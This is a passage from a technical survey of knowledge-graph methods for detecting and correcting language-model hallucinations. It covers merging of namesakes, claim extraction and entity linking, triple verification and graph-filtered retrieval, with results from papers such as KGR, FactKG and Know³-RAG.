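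By 2026, even a small model could detect most such conflicts when prompted to look for them. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini found 92% of the conflicts in material from AmbigDocs and wrongly flagged under 2% of the cases without a conflict. However, a model that can detect a conflict may still not mention it when a user asks an ordinary question.

### How true sentences make a false biography

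Suppose an encyclopedia has articles on two women called Clara Holm, both invented here. One is a swimmer, born in 1950 and still alive. The other is a chemist who lived from 1890 to 1961. A language model reads both articles and writes:

"Clara Holm was born in 1950. She swam for Denmark and won an Olympic medal. She discovered a blue dye and died in 1961."

Every statement is true of a Clara Holm, but the paragraph describes a woman who won an Olympic medal, discovered a dye and died, all by the age of eleven. FActScore looks for support for each fact separately:

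| Fact | Swimmer's article | Chemist's article | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1950 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Swam for Denmark | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Won an Olympic medal | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Discovered a blue dye | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Died in 1961 | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **5/5 = 1.0** | **3/5 = 0.6** |

The last column follows a method that Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, devised to catch this error. D-FActScore first groups the facts by the person whom a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about. Nothing in the paragraph suggests two women, so all five facts form one group. The method then links the group to the entity that fits it best, here the swimmer, and accepts only facts that her article supports. With *N* facts in all, and *e*(*g*) as the entity linked to group *g*:

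D-FActScore = (1/*N*) × the sum, over all groups *g*, of the number of facts in *g* that the sources on *e*(*g*) support

If the model had written "Another Clara Holm, a chemist, discovered a blue dye and died in 1961", those two facts would form their own group. The method would link that group to the chemist, and the paragraph would score 5/5.

Chiang and Lee found real cases of models merging people who share a name by asking for biographies under ambiguous names, with five Wikipedia passages as references. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley, an Olympic swimmer born in 1936, died at Stanford University Hospital in December 1970. The biography received a FActScore of 100%, although the man who died there was a football coach of the same name and the swimmer lived until 2022.

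Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The new score reverses the order of the two weaker models. Llama copied more of its sentences straight from the passages, which raises its FActScore, but it was worse at telling apart the people in them. Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version of the new score with GPT-3.5. This version ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators but is more lenient, giving Llama 86.4.

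D-FActScore can't detect when a model picks one of several people who share a name without saying so. A biography of the swimmer alone can get a perfect score even if the user wanted the chemist. Any checker that compares a text with a knowledge graph can also repeat FActScore's mistake of accepting a biography that mixes facts about different people. If it links "Clara Holm" to whichever entity best fits each sentence, it will find a matching triple every time. It has to identify the paragraph's subject once and keep that identifier until the text introduces someone else.

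### A fiddler and somebody's criminal record

Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports a case in which an error of this kind seems to have done real damage. Ashley MacIsaac, who has won three Juno awards, is suing Google for $1.5 million, alleging that AI Overview, its search engine's summary feature, falsely identified him as a sex offender. According to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), the statement of claim describes summaries stating that he had been sentenced for sexual assault and internet luring and placed on an offender registry for 20 years. None of this was true of him. Members of the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia complained after seeing the summaries, and a concert planned there for December 2025 was cancelled. According to The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him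 a Sex Offender*, MacIsaac says he learned of the false record only then.

The word "mixup" in the headline and details as specific as a 20-year registration suggest that the summary drew on another man's record, though a language model can also invent such details. So far, MacIsaac has lost a concert and filed a lawsuit in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. The lawsuit was still new in May 2026, so its claims were still allegations.

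### What helps

A system can match the name to a graph entry first and then fetch that entry's article. The AmbER results are the best evidence that this helps. On questions about people, the linker Bootleg ranked the right article first 67.2% of the time, against 16.7% for word matching and 13.1% for DPR's vector search. But linkers were unreliable on other kinds of query. In checking claims about films, songs and other non-human subjects, Bootleg ranked the right article first only 3.5% of the time, against 36.9% for DPR. Linking also can't settle a question that gives no clue about which person is meant, such as "Where was Abe Lincoln born?"

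Tagging passages with identifiers for the entities they mention lets a search look for an entity's number instead of its name. *LMEnt* (2025) compared retrieval from text tagged this way with searches by name, using 1,000 entities. For entities of middling popularity, the tagged text yielded at least 20 more correct passages in 40% of cases. The gains were smaller for the most famous entities, where matching the name already works fairly well, and for the rarest, which have few passages to find.

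This measures whether the system finds the right passages, but a model can still mix them up afterwards. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, every passage came with its Wikipedia title, sometimes with a label such as "(Swimmer)", and the open models still merged different people. Tags probably help more when a program uses them to separate the passages than when the model merely sees them.

When a question gives no clue about which person or place a name refers to, only asking the user can settle it. *mimeo* (2026), a system that compiles a public expert's work into instructions for AI agents, runs one web search and one model call to decide whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the person, or the program stops instead of guessing when no user is present.

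Language models rarely ask for clarification of an ambiguous question unless they are made to. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, tested 17 models on 210 questions that fit both an obscure target and a more popular alternative. The models could search the web and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. The best model, GPT-5, answered 13.73% correctly, whereas the best score with all the missing details supplied was 71.50%. Allowing up to 20 rounds raised accuracy only to 20%, while forcing the model to ask questions before answering raised it to 40%. These questions are ambiguous because their descriptions are vague, not necessarily because names are shared, so the evidence for namesakes is indirect.

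A system also has to avoid asking for clarification needlessly. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all true together. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, but only one is right for whichever Georgia the user means. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a detector called ARCHIVE, which generates candidate answers and checks each pair for contradictions. With Qwen2.5 14B as the underlying model, ARCHIVE recognised ambiguous factual questions with an F1 of 61.3, compared with 3.7 for a plain prompt and 45.3 for a prompt with instructions about ambiguity. It would still miss some ambiguous questions and ask for clarification on some clear ones.

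Listing every reading of the name spares the user a round of questions, and this approach has the most direct evidence. Given two worked examples, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of AmbigDocs questions, and its score for matching answers to the right people rose from 0.47 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues' MADAM-RAG system gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, so that several passages about a basketball player don't outweigh a single passage about a professor with the same name. The copies then debate their answers, and another model call combines them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on AmbigDocs from 51.5% to 63.0% and Llama 3.3's from 54.2% to 58.2%, but it requires many more model calls.

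An answer can list only the people the search has found. Ji and colleagues therefore had models spell out the possible meanings of a question before searching, which raised GPT-5's recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13 but barely changed the share of complete answers. Query expansion can also favour famous people. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found only one combination of methods that consistently beat an unexpanded search for both popular and unpopular meanings, and that combination rewrote the query instead of guessing at answers or keywords.

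A knowledge graph should be good at making such lists, because a program can look up every entity with a given name and run the same query on each. Ji and colleagues produced the answer key for their test this way, and people who checked a sample of the ambiguous questions judged 91.2% correct. But when the researchers let GPT-5 write the graph queries, its recall on those questions fell from 0.48 to 0.12 and its precision from 0.91 to 0.14. Many queries had faulty syntax or the wrong identifiers. A newer model may well write better queries, but a fixed program that looks up the namesakes avoids the problem.

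## How is a sentence turned into triples and checked?

Once a system knows which Chopin a sentence is about, it must identify what the sentence claims about him, find the relevant triples and decide whether they agree with the claim. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes KGR, one of the first systems to do all of this to a model's draft answer. The language models it used are long out of date, but later checkers still follow much the same steps.

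### Five steps, from draft to correction

ChatGPT received the question "When is Frédéric Chopin's father's birthday?" and answered that the father was Nicolas Chopin, born on June 17, 1771. The name is right and the date is wrong. KGR handles the draft as follows:

1. **Extract claims.** A language model splits the draft into two claims, one naming Nicolas as Frédéric's father and the other giving Nicolas's date of birth as June 17, 1771. The draft says "he was born", so the model has to replace the pronoun with the name.
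2. **Detect entities and fetch their triples.** The model picks out the names worth looking up. The system matches them to Wikidata, where Frédéric Chopin is Q1268, and fetches the subgraph around each one.
3. **Select facts.** A famous person can have hundreds of triples, so KGR divides them into chunks and has the model pick the relevant ones from each chunk. Here it keeps (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, 1771-04-15).
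4. **Verify.** The model compares each claim with the selected triples and writes a suggested correction. The first claim stands, and the second should give April 15.
5. **Rewrite.** The model revises the draft in line with the suggestions.

The question doesn't mention Nicolas Chopin, so a system that looks up only the names in the question would fetch Frédéric's triples and miss his father's date of birth. KGR can look up that date because the draft includes Nicolas's name.

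A correction can also expose another error, so KGR can repeat the steps. In one example, the question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. In the draft answer, he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. The first round changed Moscow to Rome, but the draft then had Rome as the capital of a Russian district. The second round changed the district to Lazio, the right answer.

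### What KGR gained

Guan and colleagues tried KGR on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Simple Question needs one fact per answer, while Mintaka and HotpotQA often need several. All three measure whether answers are true, so they test for hallucination in the first sense. The table gives ChatGPT's exact match scores. CRITIC checks the draft against web pages, and QKR gives the model triples about the question before it answers.

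| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 22.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | 10.0 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| CRITIC (web search) | 12.0 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| QKR (graph, question only) | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| KGR (graph, whole draft) | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

The rise from 22.0 to 58.0 on Simple Question is too large to be chance, but QKR accounts for 32 of those 36 points. Most of the gain came from showing ChatGPT the right triple, and checking the draft added little. The dataset also favours graphs, because its makers wrote the questions from Freebase, which is itself a knowledge graph.

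On the harder datasets, the differences are tiny. One question is worth about two points, so KGR beat web search on HotpotQA by a single question, and web search had the better F1 there (41.7 against 39.2). On Mintaka, KGR got the same exact match score as ChatGPT reasoning step by step without a graph. The web baseline may also be weaker than it should be, because CRITIC's developers had not released their web crawler and Guan and colleagues substituted another. The best evidence for checking the whole draft comes from an older model, text-davinci-003, which scored 22.0 on HotpotQA with QKR and 34.0 with KGR.

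The researchers traced most of KGR's wrong answers to entity detection and fact selection. Extraction, verification and rewriting were more reliable. On Mintaka, only 45% of the entities the model picked were useful, and it found 60% of those it needed. It often picked common words such as "films" or "apple", which bring in many irrelevant triples. Adding two older tools raised the share of needed entities it found to 74%, but lowered the share of picked entities that were useful to 30%. Fact selection involves the same trade-off, since fetching more triples makes it more likely that the right one is among them but harder to pick it out.

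### Matching words to relations

Fact selection is hard partly because sentences rarely use the graph's own names for relations. For example, "came from", "grew up in" and "a native of" may or may not correspond to "place of birth", so a checker can identify the right entity and still check the wrong relation.

One approach has a language model write a small program that queries the graph. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this approach rejects a true claim, "Aaron Boogaard was from Canada where one of the languages spoken is French". A program written by GPT-4o could not connect "from" to a valid path in the graph, so the system returned "false".

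DARE reverses the order by first fetching every triple attached to the entity and then having a model choose among them, so the model can't pick a relation that doesn't exist. A model then generates arguments for and against the claim and scores each side from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by less than 0.5, DARE fetches more triples. In the Boogaard case, it first found (Aaron Boogaard, placeOfBirth, Canada), which didn't settle the part about French, and the scores were 0.55 and 0.45. It then looked up Canada and found (Canada, language, French language), and the scores changed to 0.95 and 0.10. The placeOfBirth relation is still an approximation, because people can be from a country they weren't born in.

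*FactGenius* (Gautam, 2024) also shows a model the relations that the graph contains. Models sometimes miscopy names, so a second step compares each name the model chose with those in the graph by edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. It keeps matches with a similarity above 90 out of 100. This corrects spelling but doesn't take meaning into account. For example, "birthPlace" and "deathPlace" differ in only three of their ten letters, while "hometown" is spelled very differently from both.

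Vectors capture more of the meaning than keywords do. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) searches for a Wikidata property by keyword and, if that fails, uses the property with the closest vector. In *ClaimPKG*, Pham, Nguyen and Bui (2025) train a small model to turn the whole claim into a draft subgraph, which guides the search for triples that exist in the knowledge graph.

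Mistakes about relations can be dangerous in medicine, where an indication is a reason to give a drug and a contraindication is a reason not to. A checker that looked only for any link between a drug and a disease could approve a treatment because of a triple warning against it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, therefore also compare the meaning of the relations. Their system, FAITH, finds the shortest path between two entities in a medical graph of 3.4 million concepts and averages the vector similarity between the claim's relation and each relation on the path. It gives less weight to paths through very general concepts. The score still depends on the encoder giving "indication" and "contraindication" clearly different vectors, and encoders often place words with opposite meanings close together because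 they occur in similar sentences.

### What a triple leaves out

Even with the right relation, a bare triple can lose part of a sentence. Each sentence in this table means something different from its triple:

| Sentence | Bare triple | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| As of 2026, France has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments | (France, population, 64.5 million) | the date and the exclusion |
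| Chopin was not born in Paris | (Chopin, place of birth, Paris) | "not" |
| Chopin may have died of tuberculosis | (Chopin, cause of death, tuberculosis) | "may have" |
| The company says its drug cures migraine | (the drug, cures, migraine) | who says so |

In the second row, the graph contradicts the triple, so a checker could reject a true sentence. In the last row, the sentence could be true even if the drug is useless. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) is meant to prevent such losses by making the model list any attribution, cause, time, comparison or negation in a sentence before splitting it.

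The France example comes from *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), which keeps the missing details as qualifiers, much as Wikidata does. It stores the population as the main triple, attaches the year and the exclusion to it, and scores each part separately. If only the year is wrong, the statement gets two points out of three, whereas a system that treats the whole sentence as one claim would give it zero.

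Such details are common. When TriQua processed 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, 44% of the facts it extracted had at least one qualifier. Bare triples from these biographies were nearly always faithful to the text, but on longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, a judge model found that the text supported only 92.9% of bare triples, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's facts. *Wikontic* (2025) also extracts qualifiers, then fits the results to Wikidata's relations and constraints. A checker needs this step to look the facts up in Wikidata.

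Checking a short claim whole can be better than splitting it. Liu and colleagues gave models claims with the evidence for each and compared four ways of checking them. The table shows F1 for two sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Method | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, no splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Triples with qualifiers (TriQua) | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Short sentences (VeriScore) | 83.6 | 82.5 |
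| Bare triples (RefChecker) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

TriQua did worse mainly because it rejected claims that the evidence supported, since rejecting any part of a claim means rejecting the whole claim. The evidence here was text that the researchers had already found. Splitting may be more useful when a system has to search for evidence, because it can search for each part separately. A graph lookup needs at least an entity and a relation, so some splitting is hard to avoid.

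### When a different value is a contradiction

KGR could correct the birthday because a person has only one date of birth, just as Marie Curie has only one birthplace. For such relations, (*s*, *r*, *o*) and (*s*, *r*, *o*′) cannot both be true if *o* and *o*′ differ. Other relations, such as prizes won, can have several values, so a different object in the graph does not contradict the sentence.

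| Claim | Triple in the graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Chopin was born on June 17, 1771 | (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, April 15, 1771) | contradicted |
| People speak English in Canada | (Canada, language, French) | not covered |
| France had about 59 million people in 2000 | (France, population, 64.5 million), as of 2026 | not covered |
| Alex Shevelev died in Italy | (Alex Shevelev, place of death, Rome) | supported, if the graph places Rome in Italy |

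The third row shows why a checker needs qualifiers to apply the rule. A country has many populations over time but only one on a given date, so a checker that drops the dates will flag populations from different dates as contradictory. In the last row, the two places differ but are compatible, because one contains the other.

KGR has no such rule and leaves the verdict to a language model. In the Shevelev case, the model correctly rejected "Rome is the capital of the Central Federal District", but it did so because of the triple (Rome, capital of, Lazio). That doesn't follow, because a city can be the capital of several places. The same reasoning would reject "Rome is the capital of Italy". The triple (Central Federal District, capital, Moscow) does justify the rejection, because it starts from the district and gives its capital. KGR had fetched this triple in the first round but didn't cite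 it in the second.

FactGenius includes an example of a similar problem with numbers, the claim that the asteroid 1097 Vicia has a mass of 4.1 kg. The retrieved triples give a mass of 9.8 for 1097 Vicia and 4.1 for another asteroid, 1999 Hirayama. An asteroid has one mass, so the first triple contradicts the claim. A checker that only searched for "mass" and "4.1" would find both and accept the claim. The triples contain no units, and no named asteroid weighs as little as 9.8 kg, so the graph's figure has presumably lost a power of ten.

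### How the errors add up

A claim gets through the process intact only if every step is right. Suppose that a system extracts 95% of claims correctly, links 85% to the right entities, selects the right relation and triples for 90%, and compares 95% correctly. These figures are illustrative. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that the system processes correctly is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.69

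So about 31% of claims go wrong at some step, although no step fails more than 15% of the time. If an answer contains five claims, the chance that the system processes all of them correctly is 0.69⁵, or about 16%.

The errors probably aren't independent, since a convoluted sentence makes extraction, linking and comparison all harder. The share must be between 65% and 85%. It would be 65% if no claim had more than one error, and 85%, the accuracy of the weakest step, if all the errors fell on the same claims.

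The calculation also suggests that improving linking would help more than improving comparison, since a stronger model in the final step can't do much with triples about the wrong person. Perfect linking would raise the 69% to 81%, while perfect comparison would raise it to only 73%. This fits KGR's error analysis, in which the weak points were in the steps before the verdict.

If a system processes a claim incorrectly and finds no relevant triple, it can return "not covered" instead of a wrong verdict. But many systems and tests don't allow "not covered" as a verdict.

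### What the FactKG tests found

The main test of this kind is FactKG, a set of about 108,700 claims derived from DBpedia. Each claim comes with its entities already identified, so a system skips the linking step. The only labels are "supported" and "refuted". The claim "Keith Haring had a predecessor" counts as refuted because the graph lists no predecessor for him, which is a closed-world judgement.

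In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) compared several ways of reading the graph. They trained BERT, a small text encoder from 2018, on the claims with the triples written out as text. They also tested a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between entities. The table shows their results beside others on the same 9,041 test claims.

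| Method | Trained on FactKG | Sees triples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim only | yes | no | 65.2% |
| Graph neural networks | yes | yes | about 70% |
| FactGenius | yes | yes | 85% |
| DARE, with an 8-billion-parameter model | no | yes | 88.1% |
| BERT, claim and triples as text | yes | yes | 92.7% |

The graph networks, though designed for graphs, did far worse than BERT, which ignores a graph's shape. On negated claims they scored about 50%, no better than guessing, against 91.7% for BERT. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that a network that follows existing links has trouble detecting a missing one, and that BERT benefits from comparing the words of the claim with the words of each triple. However, BERT was trained on 86,367 claims of the same kind, from which it learned the rule that a missing link means "refuted", so its score may not carry over to sentences from a chatbot.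 DARE's 88.1% is impressive because it had no such training, although Li and colleagues don't compare it with the trained BERT.

Upadhyay and colleagues also gave 300 of the claims to GPT-4.1-mini. It classified 74.67% correctly from memory and 84.00% when given the triples around each entity. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.33%. Both gains are statistically significant.

Much of the improvement came from existence claims, such as "Mo Courtney had a religion", which made up 70 of the 300 claims. They mostly test whether the graph has a given relation for someone, so the graph naturally helps with them. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on them rose from 65.7% to 88.6%, which accounts for 16 of the overall net gain of 28 claims. On the other 230 claims, the net gain was 12, or about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. On claims that need several linked facts, its accuracy was 73.0%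 with or without the graph, perhaps because the triples shown reached only one link from each entity.

Giving GPT-4.1-mini the triples also caused some errors. It was right from memory but wrong with the triples in 21 cases, while the reverse happened in 49. Some of the errors came from confusing the direction of a relation, such as "prime minister to" someone with "prime minister of" somewhere. The model cited triples in every answer, but nobody checked whether they justified its verdicts.

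With the graph, the model correctly judged 93.8% of the refuted claims but only 69.9% of the supported ones. FactGenius also tends to reject true claims. It wrongly rejected 1,031 of 4,398 supported claims (23%) and wrongly accepted 328 of 4,643 refuted ones (7%). This tendency matters more in practice than in the test, where about half the claims are false. If 90 of 100 claims in a chatbot's answers were true, a checker with FactGenius's error rates would flag about 21 true claims and 9 false ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right.

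Showing a model fewer triples can help. A test claim comes with 52.5 triples on average, and about half the inputs are too long for BERT, which then loses the end. Upadhyay and colleagues trained it on a smaller set of 9,645 claims to see how much this matters:

| Triples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, cut off at BERT's limit | 52.7% |
| Ten at random | 73.5% |
| Ten chosen mainly by word overlap | 77.5% |
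| Ten chosen with GPT-4.1-mini's help | 78.9% |

Most of the gain came from shortening the input, and the language model improved on a simple word match by only 1.3 points. Selecting triples mattered more for DARE, whose accuracy fell by 15.9 points when it forwarded every triple it had fetched.

### Where the graph comes from

The systems described so far check claims against Wikidata, DBpedia or a medical database, which people compiled independently of the answer being checked. Other systems build a graph from a text. This is also called a "knowledge graph", but it organises the text without adding any knowledge to it.

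*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4 to turn the evidence texts supplied with each test into a graph of triples. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, writes roughly four questions about the claim and uses them to search the graph. DeLIVeR reached an F1 of 83.7 on political statements from LIAR, compared with 72.9 for the best competing system. It scored 84.6 against 75.2 on Wikipedia claims from FEVER, and 79.7 against 70.0 on claims from PolitiFact. However, the graph held only the evidence collected for the test, which is easier to search than all of Wikidata. In a check of 500 triples, 91.8% were accurate. The graph captured 88.5% of the key relations in the texts, so the search could not find the rest.

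*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) checks an answer against the text it should rely on. Claude 2 builds a graph from the answer by splitting it into triples, and a smaller model estimates whether the text supports each one. If any triple looks unsupported, GraphEval flags the answer and shows which one. This measures faithfulness to the text, so an answer that repeats an error in the text will pass.

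In tests on summaries of news articles, GraphEval raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) by 6.2 points on average by splitting each summary into triples instead of giving the same checking models the whole summary. The largest gain was from 61.3 to 72.4. Splitting made almost no difference on one-sentence summaries averaging 18 words, since there was little to split.

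If a single flagged triple is enough to flag an answer, false alarms are more likely in long answers. For example, if the checker wrongly flags 5% of sound triples and its errors are independent, a sound answer with ten triples has about a 40% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *Graphing the Truth* (2025) extends GraphEval by also extracting triples from the source text and comparing each triple in the answer with only the source triples that match it most closely. The checker then has less text to process, but it can't use any source detail that the extraction missed.

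In *Lie to Me*, Kale and Alfeo (2025) have the model check its own answer without outside evidence. The model splits its answer into triples, rates its confidence in each one or questions itself about it, and averages the scores. On short factual questions, self-questioning with triples raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting its own errors from 60% to 67%. On 501 sentences from biographies, confidence ratings improved from 79% to 85% for GPT-4o and from 78% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

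These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "true" and "hallucinated" that gave each method its best score. A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off also improved in most cases, so that choice doesn't fully explain the gain. But neither Kale and Alfeo nor Sansford and colleagues compared triples with plain short sentences, so the benefit may come from checking one fact at a time rather than from using triples. In the TriQua comparison, short sentences did better than bare triples.

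Self-checking also can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. If ChatGPT consistently gives June 17 as Nicolas Chopin's birth date, writing the claim as a triple adds no evidence that the date is wrong. KGR could correct the date only because Wikidata had a different one.

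## Can a graph filter the references a model reads?

The steps that check a draft answer can also check a passage before a model reads it. A system extracts triples from the passage, compares them with a graph and discards the passage if the triples look wrong. *Know³-RAG* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and also uses the graph to decide whether the model needs references at all, and to add detail to the queries that produce them.

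Know³-RAG has other language models write its references instead of searching a collection for them. The researchers chose this because earlier work had found that model-written passages can beat ordinary retrieval on complex questions. But models can hallucinate in references as well as in answers, so the filter has more errors to catch.

### How Know³-RAG works

One of the test questions depends on who taught the composer Bernhard Heiden. The system handled it as follows:

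1. **Answer without references.** The model wrote that Heiden studied under Arnold Schoenberg, which is wrong.
2. **Score the answer.** A second model extracts triples from the answer, here (Bernhard Heiden, student of, Arnold Schoenberg), and the system scores them against the graph. If the total is below a threshold, the system gives the answer to the user and stops. Here the total was too high.
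3. **Enrich the query.** The system links the names in the question to entities in the graph. For each one, it finds the relation that best matches the question and adds the entity at the other end. It also adds an entity that it predicts from the graph, in case the right link is missing. In this case, Paul Hindemith was among the entities it added.
4. **Write references.** Six models each write one passage from the plain query and one from the enriched query. Three are general models, including the one that answers the question. The others are much smaller, and their developers trained them on Wikidata, Wikipedia and YAGO, another knowledge graph.
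5. **Filter the references.** A language model discards passages that it considers irrelevant to the question. The system scores the triples in the rest and keeps the best few passages.
6. **Answer again.** The model now reads the references, and the system goes back to step 2. It allows at most two rounds of references.

In the second attempt, the model correctly wrote that Heiden studied under Hindemith, who was German.

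### What the embedding measures

Steps 2, 3 and 5 use a knowledge graph embedding, which turns every entity and relation into a vector and uses these vectors to calculate how plausible a triple is. It can therefore score triples that the graph doesn't contain. Know³-RAG uses an embedding called ComplEx, which Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues introduced in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016).

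The vectors in ComplEx consist of complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The imaginary part is a multiple of *i*, where *i*² = −1. If the subject, relation and object have the vectors *s*, *r* and *o*, then

score = Re(*r*₁*s*₁*ō*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂*ō*₂ + … )

The bar over *o* flips the sign of its imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the sum.

The flipped sign lets the score depend on the direction of a relation. With ordinary numbers, swapping the subject and object wouldn't change the product, so "Heiden was a student of Hindemith" and "Hindemith was a student of Heiden" would be scored as equally plausible. Suppose each vector has one position, with 1 for Heiden, *i* for Hindemith and *i* for "student of". The first triple scores *i* × 1 × (−*i*) = 1, and the second scores *i* × *i* × 1 = −1.

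Trouillon and colleagues treat the score as the log-odds that a triple is true, so a higher score means a more plausible triple. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives 73% for a score of 1 and 27% for a score of −1.

During training, a program adjusts the vectors until triples from the graph score high and corrupted ones score low. It makes the corrupted triples by replacing a subject or object at random, for example (Bernhard Heiden, student of, Warsaw). It counts them all as false, although a few may be true but missing from the graph. Most are also obvious nonsense, so training includes few harder choices, such as between two composers who both taught.

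Trouillon and colleagues tested ComplEx by hiding one entity in a triple and having the model rank every entity as a possible answer. On a part of Freebase with 14,951 entities, it ranked the right entity first 59.9% of the time and in the top ten 84.0% of the time. That makes it useful for suggesting candidates, but in about four cases out of ten it scored an entity that the graph didn't list as correct above the right one, which is a problem for a fact checker.

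### The relative triple score

Liu and colleagues argue that embedding scores mean little on their own, because researchers design these models to rank triples. Know³-RAG therefore compares each triple *t* with the triples in the graph that have the same subject:

*S*(*t*) = | score(*t*) − mean score of the graph's triples with the same subject |

A low value is supposed to mean that the triple is reliable. The vertical bars, which stand for the absolute value, cause a problem. Suppose that the graph's triples about Heiden have a mean score of 5.0, and that the system is judging three candidates:

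| Candidate | ComplEx score | Probability | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 99.3% | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 92.4% | 2.5 |

Candidate A is the most plausible of the three and candidate C the least, but both get a relative score of 2.5 because the formula measures distance from the mean in either direction. Even facts from the graph can score badly. If the mean of 5.0 comes from three stored triples that score 8.0, 5.0 and 2.0, two of them have a relative score of 3.0, which is worse than any of the candidates. Counting only shortfalls below the mean would fix the first problem, since A would then get 0 and C would still get 2.5.

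The system then adds up the relative scores of all the triples in an answer, so longer answers look worse. An answer with one triple that is 2.5 from the mean scores 2.5, while an answer with four triples, each only 1.0 from the mean, scores 4.0. Dividing by the number of triples would prevent this. The filter scores references in the same way, which favours passages that state few facts. Taken literally, the formula gives a passage with no triples a perfect score of 0.

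The threshold also needs a lot of adjustment. Its starting value ranges from 0.01 to 13, depending on the model and the dataset, so somebody with a new kind of question wouldn't know which value to choose. After each round, the system multiplies the threshold by 128/(1 + e^(1 − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the starting value. A threshold of 10 becomes about 1,280 after one round, while a threshold of 0.01 becomes about 0.35.

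The lowest thresholds were for PopQA, a set of questions that each ask for one fact, mostly about little-known subjects. Between 96.1% and 99.8% of these questions, depending on the model, went to the second and last round. Liu and colleagues suggest that the embedding is less reliable for obscure subjects. But with a threshold of 0.35, even an answer with a single triple 0.4 from the mean would fail, so the low threshold probably sent many questions to a second round regardless of how good the first answers were.

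### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to answer the questions. 2WikiMultiHopQA, like HotpotQA, consists mostly of questions that require several facts. The full system's exact match scores were 0.235 on HotpotQA, 0.261 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.337 on PopQA. The table shows how much each removal changed these scores.

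| Part removed | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple check | −0.005 | −0.030 | −0.006 |
| Relevance check | −0.024 | −0.033 | −0.041 |
| Both checks | −0.014 | −0.032 | −0.023 |
| Graph-enriched queries | −0.023 | −0.008 | −0.109 |
| Plain queries | −0.042 | −0.054 | −0.009 |
| Adaptive retrieval | −0.008 | −0.002 | −0.007 |

The relevance check, in which a language model reads each passage, helped more than the triple check on every dataset. The triple check made a clear difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.030, or about 377 of 12,576 questions. On HotpotQA the difference was about 37 of 7,405 questions, which could be chance.

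The triple check seems to do harm when used without the relevance check. The system then did worse on all three datasets than it did with no filter, although the difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA was tiny. The researchers conclude from these results that true but irrelevant passages mislead a model more than false ones do. That may be right, but flaws in the relative triple score could also explain the result, because it penalises highly plausible triples and long passages and so will discard some good references.

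Adaptive retrieval raised the score by less than 0.01 on each dataset. Without it, the scores were almost the same as when every question got a single round with five references.

The graph helped most by enriching the queries. Without graph-enriched queries, exact match on PopQA fell from 0.337 to 0.228. One PopQA question is "In what city was I. P. Paul born?" If the graph holds his birthplace, the system will pick that relation as the best match in step 3 and add the city to the query, so the models that write the references receive the answer. Much of the gain on PopQA is therefore probably plain lookup, which also accounted for most of KGR's gain on simple questions. The gains were much smaller on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions often need several links and a single step from the names in the question is less likely to reach the answer.

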